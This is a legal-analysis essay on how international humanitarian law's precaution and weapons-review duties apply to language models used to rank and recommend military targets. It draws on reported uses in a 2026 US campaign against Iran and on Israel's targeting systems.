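# Legal Duties of Precaution and Weapons Review for Language Models That Recommend Targets

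## The rules on attacks and where a language model enters targeting

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, limits whom and what the parties to a conflict may attack, and it requires care for civilians even in attacks on lawful targets. The same rules bind all sides, whichever of them had the right to resort to force. Just Security, an online legal forum, starts from this premise in its primer on targeting in the Iran war. States wrote the main rules on attacks into a treaty in 1977, when human analysts read the intelligence reports. Armed forces now use language models, AI models that produce text, to sort such reports, rank possible targets and draft strike options. People still order the strikes, and they and their states still bear the legal duties.

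### The rules on attacks

Distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to find out what is at the target and to limit civilian harm.

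An "attack" here means an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. A building counts as a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A workshop that repaired tanks last spring and now repairs buses may no longer qualify, so out-of-date information is a legal problem as well as a practical one.

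Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions. It begins with constant care: in all military operations, the parties must take care to spare civilians and civilian objects. More specific duties fall on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, a phrase whose reach is open to argument:

- They must do everything feasible (roughly, everything practically possible at the time) to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection.
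- They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it.
- They must hold back from an attack that would probably cause excessive civilian harm.

Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must give civilians effective warning unless circumstances prevent it. When several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Neighbouring articles require the parties, when in doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house, school or place of worship is not serving the enemy's military action.

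Article 36 applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must then determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Officials carry out this weapons review, usually long before anyone has a particular target in mind. The article's full wording is in *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, in the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). It is disputed whether software that only advises is a "means or method" of warfare.

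### Treaty, custom and policy

Additional Protocol I has 175 parties, including China, France and Germany, but several of the states most relevant here are not among them. The United States signed in 1977 but decided in 1986 not to ratify. According to the ILA American Branch (2016), the US arm of the International Law Association, one particular concern was that the treaty might give non-state groups the combatant privileges of regular armies. Iran signed but never ratified, and Israel has not joined. Articles 57 and 36 therefore did not bind any of the three as treaty law in the war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran in 2026. The ICRC has complained that the common rules are in doubt because some states, several of them at war, remain outside the Protocols.

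Customary law binds states even if they never signed a treaty containing the same rule. It arises when states generally follow a practice because they regard it as law. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)*, part of a study of customary law for the ICRC, concluded that state practice has made the duties of constant care and feasible precautions binding as custom. An ICRC outline pairs each main duty in Article 57 with a rule from that study. Additional Protocol I deals with international armed conflicts, mainly wars between states, but the ICRC explains that the customary rules on hostilities also cover conflicts with armed groups.

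Customary law has no single agreed text, however, and a state outside the treaty can accept the rule without accepting every word of Article 57. An Israeli speaker took roughly this view at a round table, speaking in a personal capacity. The speaker said it is widely accepted that custom requires certain precautions in attack, but that states disagree about their exact scope and phrasing (International Institute of Humanitarian Law [IIHL], 2021).

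The weapons review is less firmly established as customary law. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, hold that Article 36 "arguably" reflects custom and so would also bind states that are not party to the treaty, but they acknowledge that scholars disagree. Policy, meaning the rules that a state or an alliance sets for its own forces, ranks below treaty and custom. A government can tighten or drop a policy when it likes, and a breach of policy alone does not violate international law.

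### From a commander's aim to a damage report

The targeting cycle is the sequence of steps that starts with a commander's aim and continues through finding, vetting and approving a target, striking it, and assessing the result. Different armed forces divide the cycle in different ways. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets out the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine, divides it into six phases that staff may repeat or run at the same time.

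The targeting cycle starts when a commander states objectives and priorities, sets criteria for identifying targets, and decides who may approve them. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* describes the US strikes on Iran as beginning at Central Command in Tampa, Florida, where a commander generates options for scenarios from bombing nuclear sites to toppling the regime.

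Intelligence staff then work from a target database, which at Central Command holds thousands of possible targets. US regional commands keep these databases for their campaign and contingency plans, so an entry can exist well before a war starts, and doctrine calls for continuous updating. Analysts develop each target by asking what function it performs for the adversary and what action against it would serve the commander's aim. They may start with a whole system, such as fuel supply, and work down to its components and then to single elements of a component.

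The no-strike list is the counterpart to the database and names places that forces should not hit. In a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), the alliance's targeting doctrine, Germany pointed out that an entry may rest on policy, so not every attack on a listed place breaks the law. A place's absence from the list also does not make it a lawful target. An attacker must still verify it, since it could be a hospital that nobody added to the list.

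Next, planners match weapons to targets. They compare the available capabilities with the part of the target they want to affect, and they estimate the damage to nearby people and buildings. The legal duties to choose means that minimise civilian harm and to judge proportionality both depend on this work.

Military lawyers advise throughout on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when its troops may use force. They have no veto in the US system. The commander makes the decision and bears the legal duty that goes with it. Hvylya's *The ultimate lawyer is the commander* relays a former American commander's remark to The Economist that the lawyer's answer takes the form "You can do that, but here are the consequences."

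The results feed into the war plan. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves a ranked list of targets and assigns forces to them. Units then receive tasking orders and plan their missions in detail. This process is called deliberate targeting, and it covers targets that staff know about in advance. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period, and staff must do the same work in much less time.

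The difference between planned and dynamic targeting affects how recently a target was last checked before a strike. In its reservation to the NATO doctrine, Italy accepted a fixed requirement for positive identification during the execution phase only for dynamic targets. A planned strike may therefore rely more on information already in the target's file, although the duty to cancel continues until the weapon lands or can no longer be recalled.

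After the strike, staff assess the damage and whether the strike had its intended effect. They enter their findings in the database, which may prompt a second strike, so a mistake in the assessment can restart the targeting cycle with false information.

### Where the software sits

Decision-support systems inform or recommend military decisions that a person then makes. They have existed since the 1970s, when developers built them from elaborate decision trees. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, and that debates should specify the system. Militaries use at least three kinds of AI in targeting.

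Image recognition labels what cameras and other sensors pick up, such as a vehicle, a structure or a change in terrain. Analysts use it to develop targets, crews use it to track them during a mission, and assessors use it to judge the damage afterwards.

Data-fusion software can combine many such streams on one screen, including satellite pictures, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and alert an operator when a chosen pattern appears. The US military's Maven Smart System is one example. KTVZ reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, showed it moving possible targets into a "workflow" for leaders, a job that had previously taken eight or nine systems.

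A language model usually sits on top of these tools and handles text. Its functions fall at different points in the cycle:

- **Answering queries.** An analyst asks in plain English which sites in a district have seen new truck traffic, and the model searches the records and words a reply.
- **Summarising and translating.** The model condenses intercepts and reports for a target folder or a commander's briefing.
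- **Ranking.** It orders entries in the database against the commander's priorities.
- **Drafting.** It proposes courses of action, pairs targets with munitions, or writes the text of a plan.

Companies already sell the last of these. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) mention a US start-up that advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for a given target, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The chatbot's training data reportedly included military doctrine and IHL. In June 2025, Blanchard and Bruun thought that AI support for a commander's overall aims was still more an aspiration than a reality. The gap between the two has since narrowed. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, describes the military using Anthropic's Claude in the Iran war to simulate battlefield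 scenarios and speed up target analysis.

When these tools are combined, their errors accumulate. Image recognition can mistake a bus for a military truck, and fusion software can attach a phone to the wrong person. A language model can invent a detail or repeat an earlier mistake as fact. If the image software marked an object as a probable truck but the summary lists it as a truck, the commander reading the file won't see that the identification was uncertain.

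### Retrieving, recommending and attacking

A tool that retrieves information, a tool that recommends a target, and an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets once someone has activated it, are three different things, though public discussion often conflates them. A fictional case helps to distinguish them. In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, an army is watching a town across the border. Software flags a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. A phone enters the area and sends a text in a dialect that the analyst cannot read, and a machine translation contains the words "launching soon". Telecoms records link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. A scoring system rates how likely he is to belong to the opposing army at seven out of ten, which is the threshold for classing him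 as a member.

The table sets out what each kind of tool might do with this file.

| Tool | What it would put out | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval tool | The truck sightings, the text in both languages, the phone's registration, and any no-strike entry for the building | What the records mean, whether anything is missing, and whether there is a target at all |
| Recommending tool | "Nominate the community centre; priority high; strike before the trucks leave", with a suggested munition | Whether to accept the nomination, after checking the evidence and weighing the expected civilian harm |
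| Autonomous weapon system | A strike on whatever matches its target profile, such as a loaded truck leaving the site | Beforehand: the profile, the area, the duration and whether the attack would be lawful. Afterwards: at most, whether to intervene |

The score leaves many of the legal questions in this file unanswered. A seven is an estimate about Christo's membership. It does not establish that the community centre is a military objective, which depends on how the building is used and what advantage destroying it would bring, and it does not cover the other people there. Later in the story, a drone's software classifies four figures loading crates as military-aged males, based on their size and gait. That is not a legal category, and a man of 25 may be a civilian. Under the treaty, if there is doubt about whether any of the four is a civilian, that person is presumed to be one. The analyst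 has three minutes to review the evidence on Christo, skips part of it and confirms the rating.

According to Blanchard and Bruun, decision support differs from autonomous weapons mainly in who makes the particular decision to strike. An autonomous weapon system carries out a general decision that people made in advance, and it operates only in the execution phase. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Before activating the weapon, the user has to judge whether its use is legal and foresee what it will do. Decision support can be used in any phase of targeting, and its errors cause harm only when someone acts on them. The legal concern with decision support is therefore how far a person may rely on its output, rather than whether the user can foresee a weapon's behaviour.

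In practice the categories overlap. The Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it engages targets by itself. Retrieving and recommending are even harder to separate with a language model, because the same program does both, depending on how the user words the request. "Show me activity at the community centre" is a search. "Which of these twelve sites should we hit first?" asks for a recommendation. Even a search involves selection. If the reply leaves out a report that families shelter in the building at night, the analyst may never know to ask about them. Blanchard and Bruun warn that decision support can in effect become an autonomous weapon if operators approve whatever the system proposes.

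## What is reported about language models in recent campaigns

The fullest public record of a language model used in targeting comes from Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Much of that record comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. Officials who spoke openly mostly described the Maven platform as a whole. Maven combines a language model with older image-recognition and data-fusion software, so statements about the platform often don't specify what the language model did.

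### The campaign against Iran

The scale of the bombing of Iran is well established. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what US forces could have managed before Maven. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that on 8 April the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 in Iran's industrial base. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

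A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but this rate doesn't show how long reviewers had for each target, because many people review targets in parallel and staff can check planned targets before a war starts. The Pentagon has not published how many of the 13,000 targets were planned and how many were dynamic targets, which leave less time for review.

The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic* gives the most detailed account of the software's role. Three people familiar with Maven told the newspaper that the platform, with Anthropic's Claude embedded in it, was helping to provide real-time targeting and prioritize targets. Two of them said that while the United States was planning a possible attack, Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance.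 Only one person said that the pairing turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations, and that the AI tools also evaluated strikes afterwards.

Other newsrooms confirmed that the military was using Claude, with less detail about how. Two sources told CBS News that US forces had used it in the opening attack and were still using it (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*). According to Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), the Wall Street Journal listed "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" among its uses at Central Command. These reports may not be independent, since the same few people can talk to several news outlets. A named official, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer Cameron Stanley, has since supported the basic point by discussing how long it would take to move away from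 the Anthropic products then in use in the Iran operations (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

The Guardian reported more than the Post. According to its report, as relayed in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, Palantir's system also recommends weapons, taking account of stockpiles and of each munition's record in earlier strikes on comparable targets. It also applies automated reasoning to the question of whether a strike has a legal basis. That would bring software into the military lawyer's part of the targeting cycle. However, this account does not identify Claude as the component of Palantir's system that does the legal evaluation.

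Claude reportedly had a role earlier, in the US raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. The Post reported this, as did The Wall Street Journal, which cited unnamed sources, according to The American Bazaar. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said on the record only that Anthropic asked Palantir after the raid about the use of its AI (Fortune, 2026).

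### Did Claude recommend targets?

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* disputes the usual reading of these reports and describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that simplifies the operator's job but does not itself recommend targets. According to the article, Maven generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage, while Claude helps to synchronise the modules that do this work.

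Defense One gives two reasons for the claim that Claude makes no recommendations. The first is that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than language models, so Claude "appears to be" an add-on. The second is that Shashank Joshi of The Economist has described Claude's role as coordination. The age of the other modules shows that Maven could work without a language model, but not what planners did with the model once they had it. The claim therefore rests on one journalist's description.

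The available information about Maven's language-model tools is consistent with either version. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that describe a tool for analysing uploaded files, a studio for building assistants that use an organisation's own information, and a way to build functions on a language model without writing code. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of image detections and find patterns across time. They can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. These tasks go beyond those of an interface but do not include naming a building to bomb. Klare states without qualification that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank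 them by strategic importance. He does not say which component does the ranking.

The Post and Defense One may both be right. The Post's sources attributed the hundreds of suggestions to Maven with Claude inside it. A planner who types a request to Claude and receives a ranked list may not know whether Claude or an older scoring module ranked it.

Anthropic probably could not settle the question either. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon has used a dedicated government version of Claude through partner platforms since March 2025. Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses it. A monitoring tool records risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic cannot access the scores. Its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and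 prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare". The court described that policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce technically.

### Why the difference matters in law

Suppose a planner asks Maven for Iranian command posts near a port, and the reply lists a warehouse. If Claude only fetched the entry, an analyst or another module had already classified the warehouse as a command post. The planner needs to know how old that classification is, what evidence supports it, and whether Claude's reply omitted a caveat or a no-strike entry. If Claude inferred the classification from intercepts and truck movements, there may be no earlier human judgment to consult, so the planner has to test the inference against the underlying reports.

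The duty to verify a target applies whether the tool retrieves information or nominates targets, and for the United States it rests on customary international law. The check required depends on how the tool is used. The main risks with a retrieval tool are missing and outdated data, but when a tool nominates targets, the planner also has to check whether its conclusion follows from the evidence.

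The Post's sources said that the system ranked targets by importance. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, customary law requires planners to prefer the one that endangers civilians least. A list sorted by importance alone doesn't help them do this, and it may lead a hurried planner to choose a different target.

The difference between the two accounts also matters for the weapons review, which the United States is obliged to conduct, if at all, only under an arguable rule of customary international law. A program that proposes whom or what to attack is easier to describe as part of a "means or method of warfare" than a program that finds documents. If Claude was only an interface, the case for review would be stronger for Maven as a whole, or for the modules that generate the targets.

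### What officials say about human selection

Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, according to Defense One. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports in its headline that humans make the final decisions. Unlike the duty to verify targets, which is part of customary international law, the requirement that humans select them is only policy.

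According to Klare, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said in a video briefing on 11 March that the tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react. When CBS News asked about Claude, Michael named milder tasks, such as synthesising documents and making supply chains more efficient. CBS News described these as "among other tasks".

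At a Palantir conference on 12 March, Stanley said that Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action, including the angle of attack and the munitions. Commanders can then select a strike package by clicking on a screen. CSIS describes public Pentagon demonstrations in which a user picks a target detected by image recognition, compares nearby aircraft or other assets by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen.

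All of this is compatible with a human selecting every target. But it doesn't show how long reviewers spend on a nomination, whether they see the underlying evidence or only a summary, or how often they reject what Maven proposes, so an outsider can't tell whether selection by a human amounts to verification. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus that sharply criticizes Maven, concedes that the reports do not establish that AI independently chose every target.

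### Maven's growth and its changing models

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that, according to James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, the number was about 50,000 in January 2026 and had passed 100,000 by 22 September. Mazol linked the increase to the Iran campaign and said that Maven was spreading to all the commands and to the National Guard Bureau. Not all of these users choose targets, since Maven also handles logistics, battlefield tracking and intelligence sharing with allies.

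On 9 March 2026, during the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. His memo set a deadline of 30 September, the end of the fiscal year, and gave oversight to Stanley's office. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion battle-management platform, according to CSIS.

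An often-repeated figure for Maven's staff savings comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, not from the Iran war. In those exercises, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. The exercises mostly predate Claude's integration, which began in late 2024. CSIS repeats an estimate from Manson's book, in which an unnamed official said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

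Claude is no longer in Maven. The Pentagon moved to other suppliers after falling out with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use. Michael said on 10 September that Maven had switched "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude, and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, faster than both. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, also said that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced", according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026).

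It is less clear when Grok arrived. In June, Stanley gave a sworn declaration in a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, over gas turbines at an xAI data centre. The Debrief (2026) quotes him as saying that a government version of Grok is inside Maven, where its uses include "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". He added that Maven "workflows" had enabled US forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours during Epic Fury, and he credited Grok with the efficiency. The Debrief also wrote that Grok had fired the missiles, which goes well beyond what Stanley said.

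The declaration is hard to reconcile with what Stanley said in the spring. On 17 March, as Bloomberg reported, he expected to need more than a month even to start the transition from Anthropic's products, and the 38 days counted by the White House ended in early April. Grok may have run alongside Claude, or the 96 hours may have come later. The declaration doesn't specify when forces used Grok, as noted in a report reposted by Spill. It also supported the Justice Department's argument in court that cutting off xAI's power would harm national security. Still, it is sworn testimony from the responsible official, and it connects a named language model with targeting more directly than any other official statement on the campaign.

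The change of models matters for precautions because different models make different mistakes. Analysts who had learned what Claude tended to leave out of a summary could not assume that ChatGPT or Grok would leave out the same things.

### Israel's systems

The Israeli systems that appear most often in this debate, Gospel and Lavender, are not language models. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. It learns which characteristics known militants share, then looks for those characteristics in surveillance data on the wider population.

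Most public information about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that the army relied on it heavily in the first weeks of the Gaza war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male.

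The same investigation reported that the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% correct. Responsible Statecraft calls the other 10% a false positive rate, but more exactly it is the share of marked people whom the system marked wrongly. If that share held for all 37,000 marked people, about 3,700 would have been on the list by mistake.

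The Israeli military rejected this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives approved for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. This denial contradicts the officers' description of Lavender. It addresses the 20 seconds less directly, because the military cited its rules while the officer described what happened in practice. The military has been more open about Gospel, and said on its website in 2023 that the system used automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace.

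The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, had trained a language model on a large collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. Three former security officials confirmed the project, and a technologist who had worked on it described it at a public conference in Tel Aviv. The unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about people under surveillance. Training was still under way in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had begun to use the model. The military declined to discuss the model in detail.

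A month later The New York Times reported that Israeli officers had used an Arabic-language chatbot during the war to analyse messages and social media posts. The chatbot sometimes failed to recognise slang, so dialect specialists had to correct its work. Neither report shows a language model nominating someone for attack. They point to a risk earlier in the targeting cycle, where a misread phrase in an intercept can become evidence that a person belongs to an armed group. Israel's duty to verify targets, in both Gaza and Iran, comes from customary international law.

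During the Iran war, CBS News asked the Israeli military whether it was using Claude too, and received no answer.

### Ukraine and NATO

Public accounts of military AI in Ukraine deal mostly with image recognition, which helps drones follow targets and analysts find vehicles in video. The closest well-documented technology to a language model is speech software. Wired reported in 2022 that the US company Primer had adapted its tools to transcribe and translate intercepted Russian radio traffic. No reports comparable to those about Maven describe a language model ranking targets for Ukrainian forces. Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Articles 36 and 57 would both bind it as treaty law if it adopted such a tool.

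NATO signed a contract for its own version of Maven in 2025. According to the Washington Post, a NATO video presents the system as giving commanders a video-game-like view of the battle. Most NATO members are parties to the Protocol, so an allied officer and an American officer could use the same system under different treaty obligations.

### How firm the claims are

Officials have confirmed the size of the campaign and Maven's role in it. There is less evidence about what the language models contributed to particular targets.

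| Basis | Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Officially confirmed | US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days with Maven's help | The White House; Stanley, in Harper |
| Officially confirmed | Maven generates courses of action and proposes units and munitions | Stanley, in Klare |
| Officially confirmed | The military used Anthropic products in the Iran operations | Stanley, as paraphrased by Bloomberg |
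| Officially confirmed, dates unclear | Grok supports targeting in Maven | Stanley's sworn declaration, in The Debrief |
| Officially confirmed | Israel's Gospel helps to produce targets quickly | The Israeli military |
| Several unnamed sources | Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave coordinates and ranked them | Two people, in The Washington Post |
| Several unnamed sources | US forces used Claude in the Maduro raid | The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post |
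| Several unnamed sources, denied | Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants | Israeli officers, in +972 Magazine |
| Several unnamed sources and a public talk | Unit 8200 trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian communications | The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call |
| One source | Claude coordinates other modules and does not recommend targets | Joshi, as cited by Defense One |
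| One source | AI turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations | One unnamed person, in The Washington Post |
| One source | Language models make targeting five times faster | One unnamed official, in Manson's book |
| One source, disputed | An officer spent about 20 seconds on each Lavender target | One unnamed officer, in +972 Magazine |

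## Whether the duty of precaution covers advice as well as firing

Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, find overwhelming agreement among states and scholars that IHL governs military AI whether or not the system is a weapon, but much less agreement on how particular rules apply. Article 57(2) of Additional Protocol I sets out precautions "with respect to attacks", and Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence. A language model that ranks targets commits no act of violence, so the precautions might be read as covering pilots and gunners but not advice.

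The case for covering advice runs as follows:

1. Article 57(2) binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", whatever tools they use.
2. Building a target list is part of planning an attack.
3. Someone who relies on a model's output to build or approve the list is therefore doing what the rule governs. The duty falls on that person and on the state, never on the software.

This argument is about treaty wording for parties to the Protocol, such as the United Kingdom, and about customary law for the United States and Israel, which are not parties. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) treats Article 57(2) as customary law that binds every state. But an argument that depends on the exact phrase "plan or decide" has less force against a state that never accepted the treaty's wording.

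### The same duty with a different tool

Article 57(2)(a) places its duties on people and mentions no technology. A commander who relies on a model instead of a staff officer's map still has to verify the target. Sari and Evans write that people who delegate a task to a machine keep their duty to respect the law. Blanchard and Bruun add that IHL lets people use automated tools for parts of their legal assessments, but only within limits that states still debate.

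Not every part of Article 57 applies to the use of an advisory system. One precaution concerns the choice of "means and methods of attack", and Sari and Evans argue that a system which only informs a commander's decision is neither. Aerial bombardment is a method because it defines how the force reaches the target, whereas preparing slides on a computer for a targeting meeting is not. They make an exception for a system whose nominations go straight to the units that strike, with no decision in between. The duties to verify the target and to refrain from disproportionate attacks still apply to a commander who uses an advisory system. The duty to choose means carefully surely applies too when the model advises on which bomb to drop, because the bomb is a means of attack even if the model isn't.

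### Lists made months before an order

The premise that list-building is planning is harder to defend. Wolf (2025) gives the fullest defence in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, which breaks the work into stages. Officials first decide which class of people or objects they may lawfully attack, such as the members of an armed group. They then choose a method and features for sorting individuals into that class, do the sorting, and locate the person or object. Because a mistake at any stage can lead to an attack on a civilian, Wolf concludes that the duty to verify covers every stage.

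Wolf illustrates this with a factory that staff, after carefully studying the evidence, correctly conclude is a military objective. To protect the crews, commanders then order the attack from so high up that the crews cannot tell the target from similar civilian factories. If the duty covered only the legal conclusion, this attack would not breach it, even though the crews might bomb a civilian factory. He also cites the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. The committee wrote that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information on "potential targets". Much of that work comes before anyone orders a strike.

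One weakness of reasoning from the rule's purpose is that it has no obvious stopping point. Better training for translators also reduces mistakes, but nobody would call a language school part of planning an attack. The treaty also refers to planning "an attack", and an analyst who records several thousand sites for a contingency plan may have no attack in mind.

Israel's defenders make a related point about its systems. According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, the Israeli military confines its AI tools to gathering intelligence early in a target's "life cycle", and later stages include corroboration and review by legal advisers. That account assigns compliance to the people who later check the list, without denying that the duty exists. The defence depends on the quality of those checks, and it fails if the reviewers see only what the same system produced. Dorsey and Bo (2025),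 in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examined Israel's reported use of these systems. They concluded that the systems are increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences.

Article 57 also applies only once an armed conflict begins. It does not yet cover an analyst who enters a barracks in a database two years before a war, but it does cover a planner who copies that entry into a strike plan after the war starts. The planner cannot cite the analyst's work as proof of verification without knowing what the analyst checked and whether the findings still hold. The case for calling list-building "planning" is much stronger during a conflict, because commanders have set their objectives and staff select sites in order to strike them.

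Whether the compiler was "planning" matters less to the people at the site than whether anyone checks the entry again. The label makes little difference if a planner always does. If nobody does, the compiler's work was the target's only verification, and that work is difficult to describe as anything but part of the plan.

### Analysts, engineers and contractors

Delegates at the conference that drafted the Protocol worried about the phrase "those who plan or decide". Switzerland called it ambiguous and feared that it would burden junior personnel with their superiors' responsibilities. It said it would read the duties as applying only to the high command. Several other delegations, including Austria and Sweden, had similar worries. But the 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which Jensen quotes, records that a very large majority wanted one provision for all situations, including close combat,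 in which a junior officer may have to make very serious decisions about civilians. It therefore makes more sense to identify those who plan by what they actually decide than by their rank.

Under that test, an intelligence analyst who nominates a building for attack is planning the attack, at least when the nomination goes into a strike plan, but an engineer who keeps the servers running is not.

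It is harder to say whether the duty covers the person who sets a ranking threshold. Suppose a system scores 10,000 residents of a district from 1 to 100, and 200 of them are in fact fighters. With the threshold at 80, it flags 150 fighters and 50 civilians. At 70, it flags 190 fighters and 400 civilians. Lowering the threshold therefore adds 350 civilians to the list before any analyst opens a file. In Wolf's scheme, setting the threshold is a choice about how to classify people, and so a stage of verification. If a commander picks the number and an engineer types it in, the commander has made the choice. If the engineer picks it while the system is supporting live operations, "planning" seems a fair description of the engineer's work, although it stretches the ordinary sense of the word because the engineer may not know of any strike. Even if a court rejected that reading, the commander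 who uses the list would still have to find out what the threshold was.

Such cases are likely to be common. In an interview published by the University of Amsterdam (2026), the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska describes engineers working alongside commanders and constantly updating the data, models and interface. A code change can alter the list of targets a planner sees the next day.

Jensen would go further and include people in "research, production, review, and approval". He argues that this broad reading leaves no accountability gap. The drafting debate he cites offers little support for it, since that debate was about military rank. Sari and Evans point out that few rules of IHL deal directly with the design and development of weapons or methods of warfare, and that private companies are not bound by states' obligation to respect the Geneva Conventions. A programmer who trained a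 general-purpose model two years earlier, with no operation in mind, did not plan an attack in any ordinary sense.

A state cannot avoid the duty by contracting the work out. If a company acts on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, the law treats the company's conduct as the state's own, and the state must ensure that this conduct complies with IHL. Criminal law separately governs whether an individual contractor or engineer could also face prosecution.

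People who neither plan nor decide on an attack must also act if they see a problem. Jensen quotes the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding statement of the law on cyber operations by a group of experts that included him. The experts thought that anyone involved must take appropriate steps if they learn that a target may be protected. By the same reasoning, an engineer who notices that the software labels ambulances as troop carriers has to tell someone.

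### Constant care

The duty of constant care in Article 57(1) is broader, because it covers all "military operations" and does not mention attacks or planners. The 1987 commentary defines these as movements, manoeuvres and "other activities whatsoever" that armed forces carry out "with a view to combat". Sorting intercepts to find targets easily fits that definition, and so does adjusting the software that sorts them. As a customary duty, constant care would also bind the United States and Israel.

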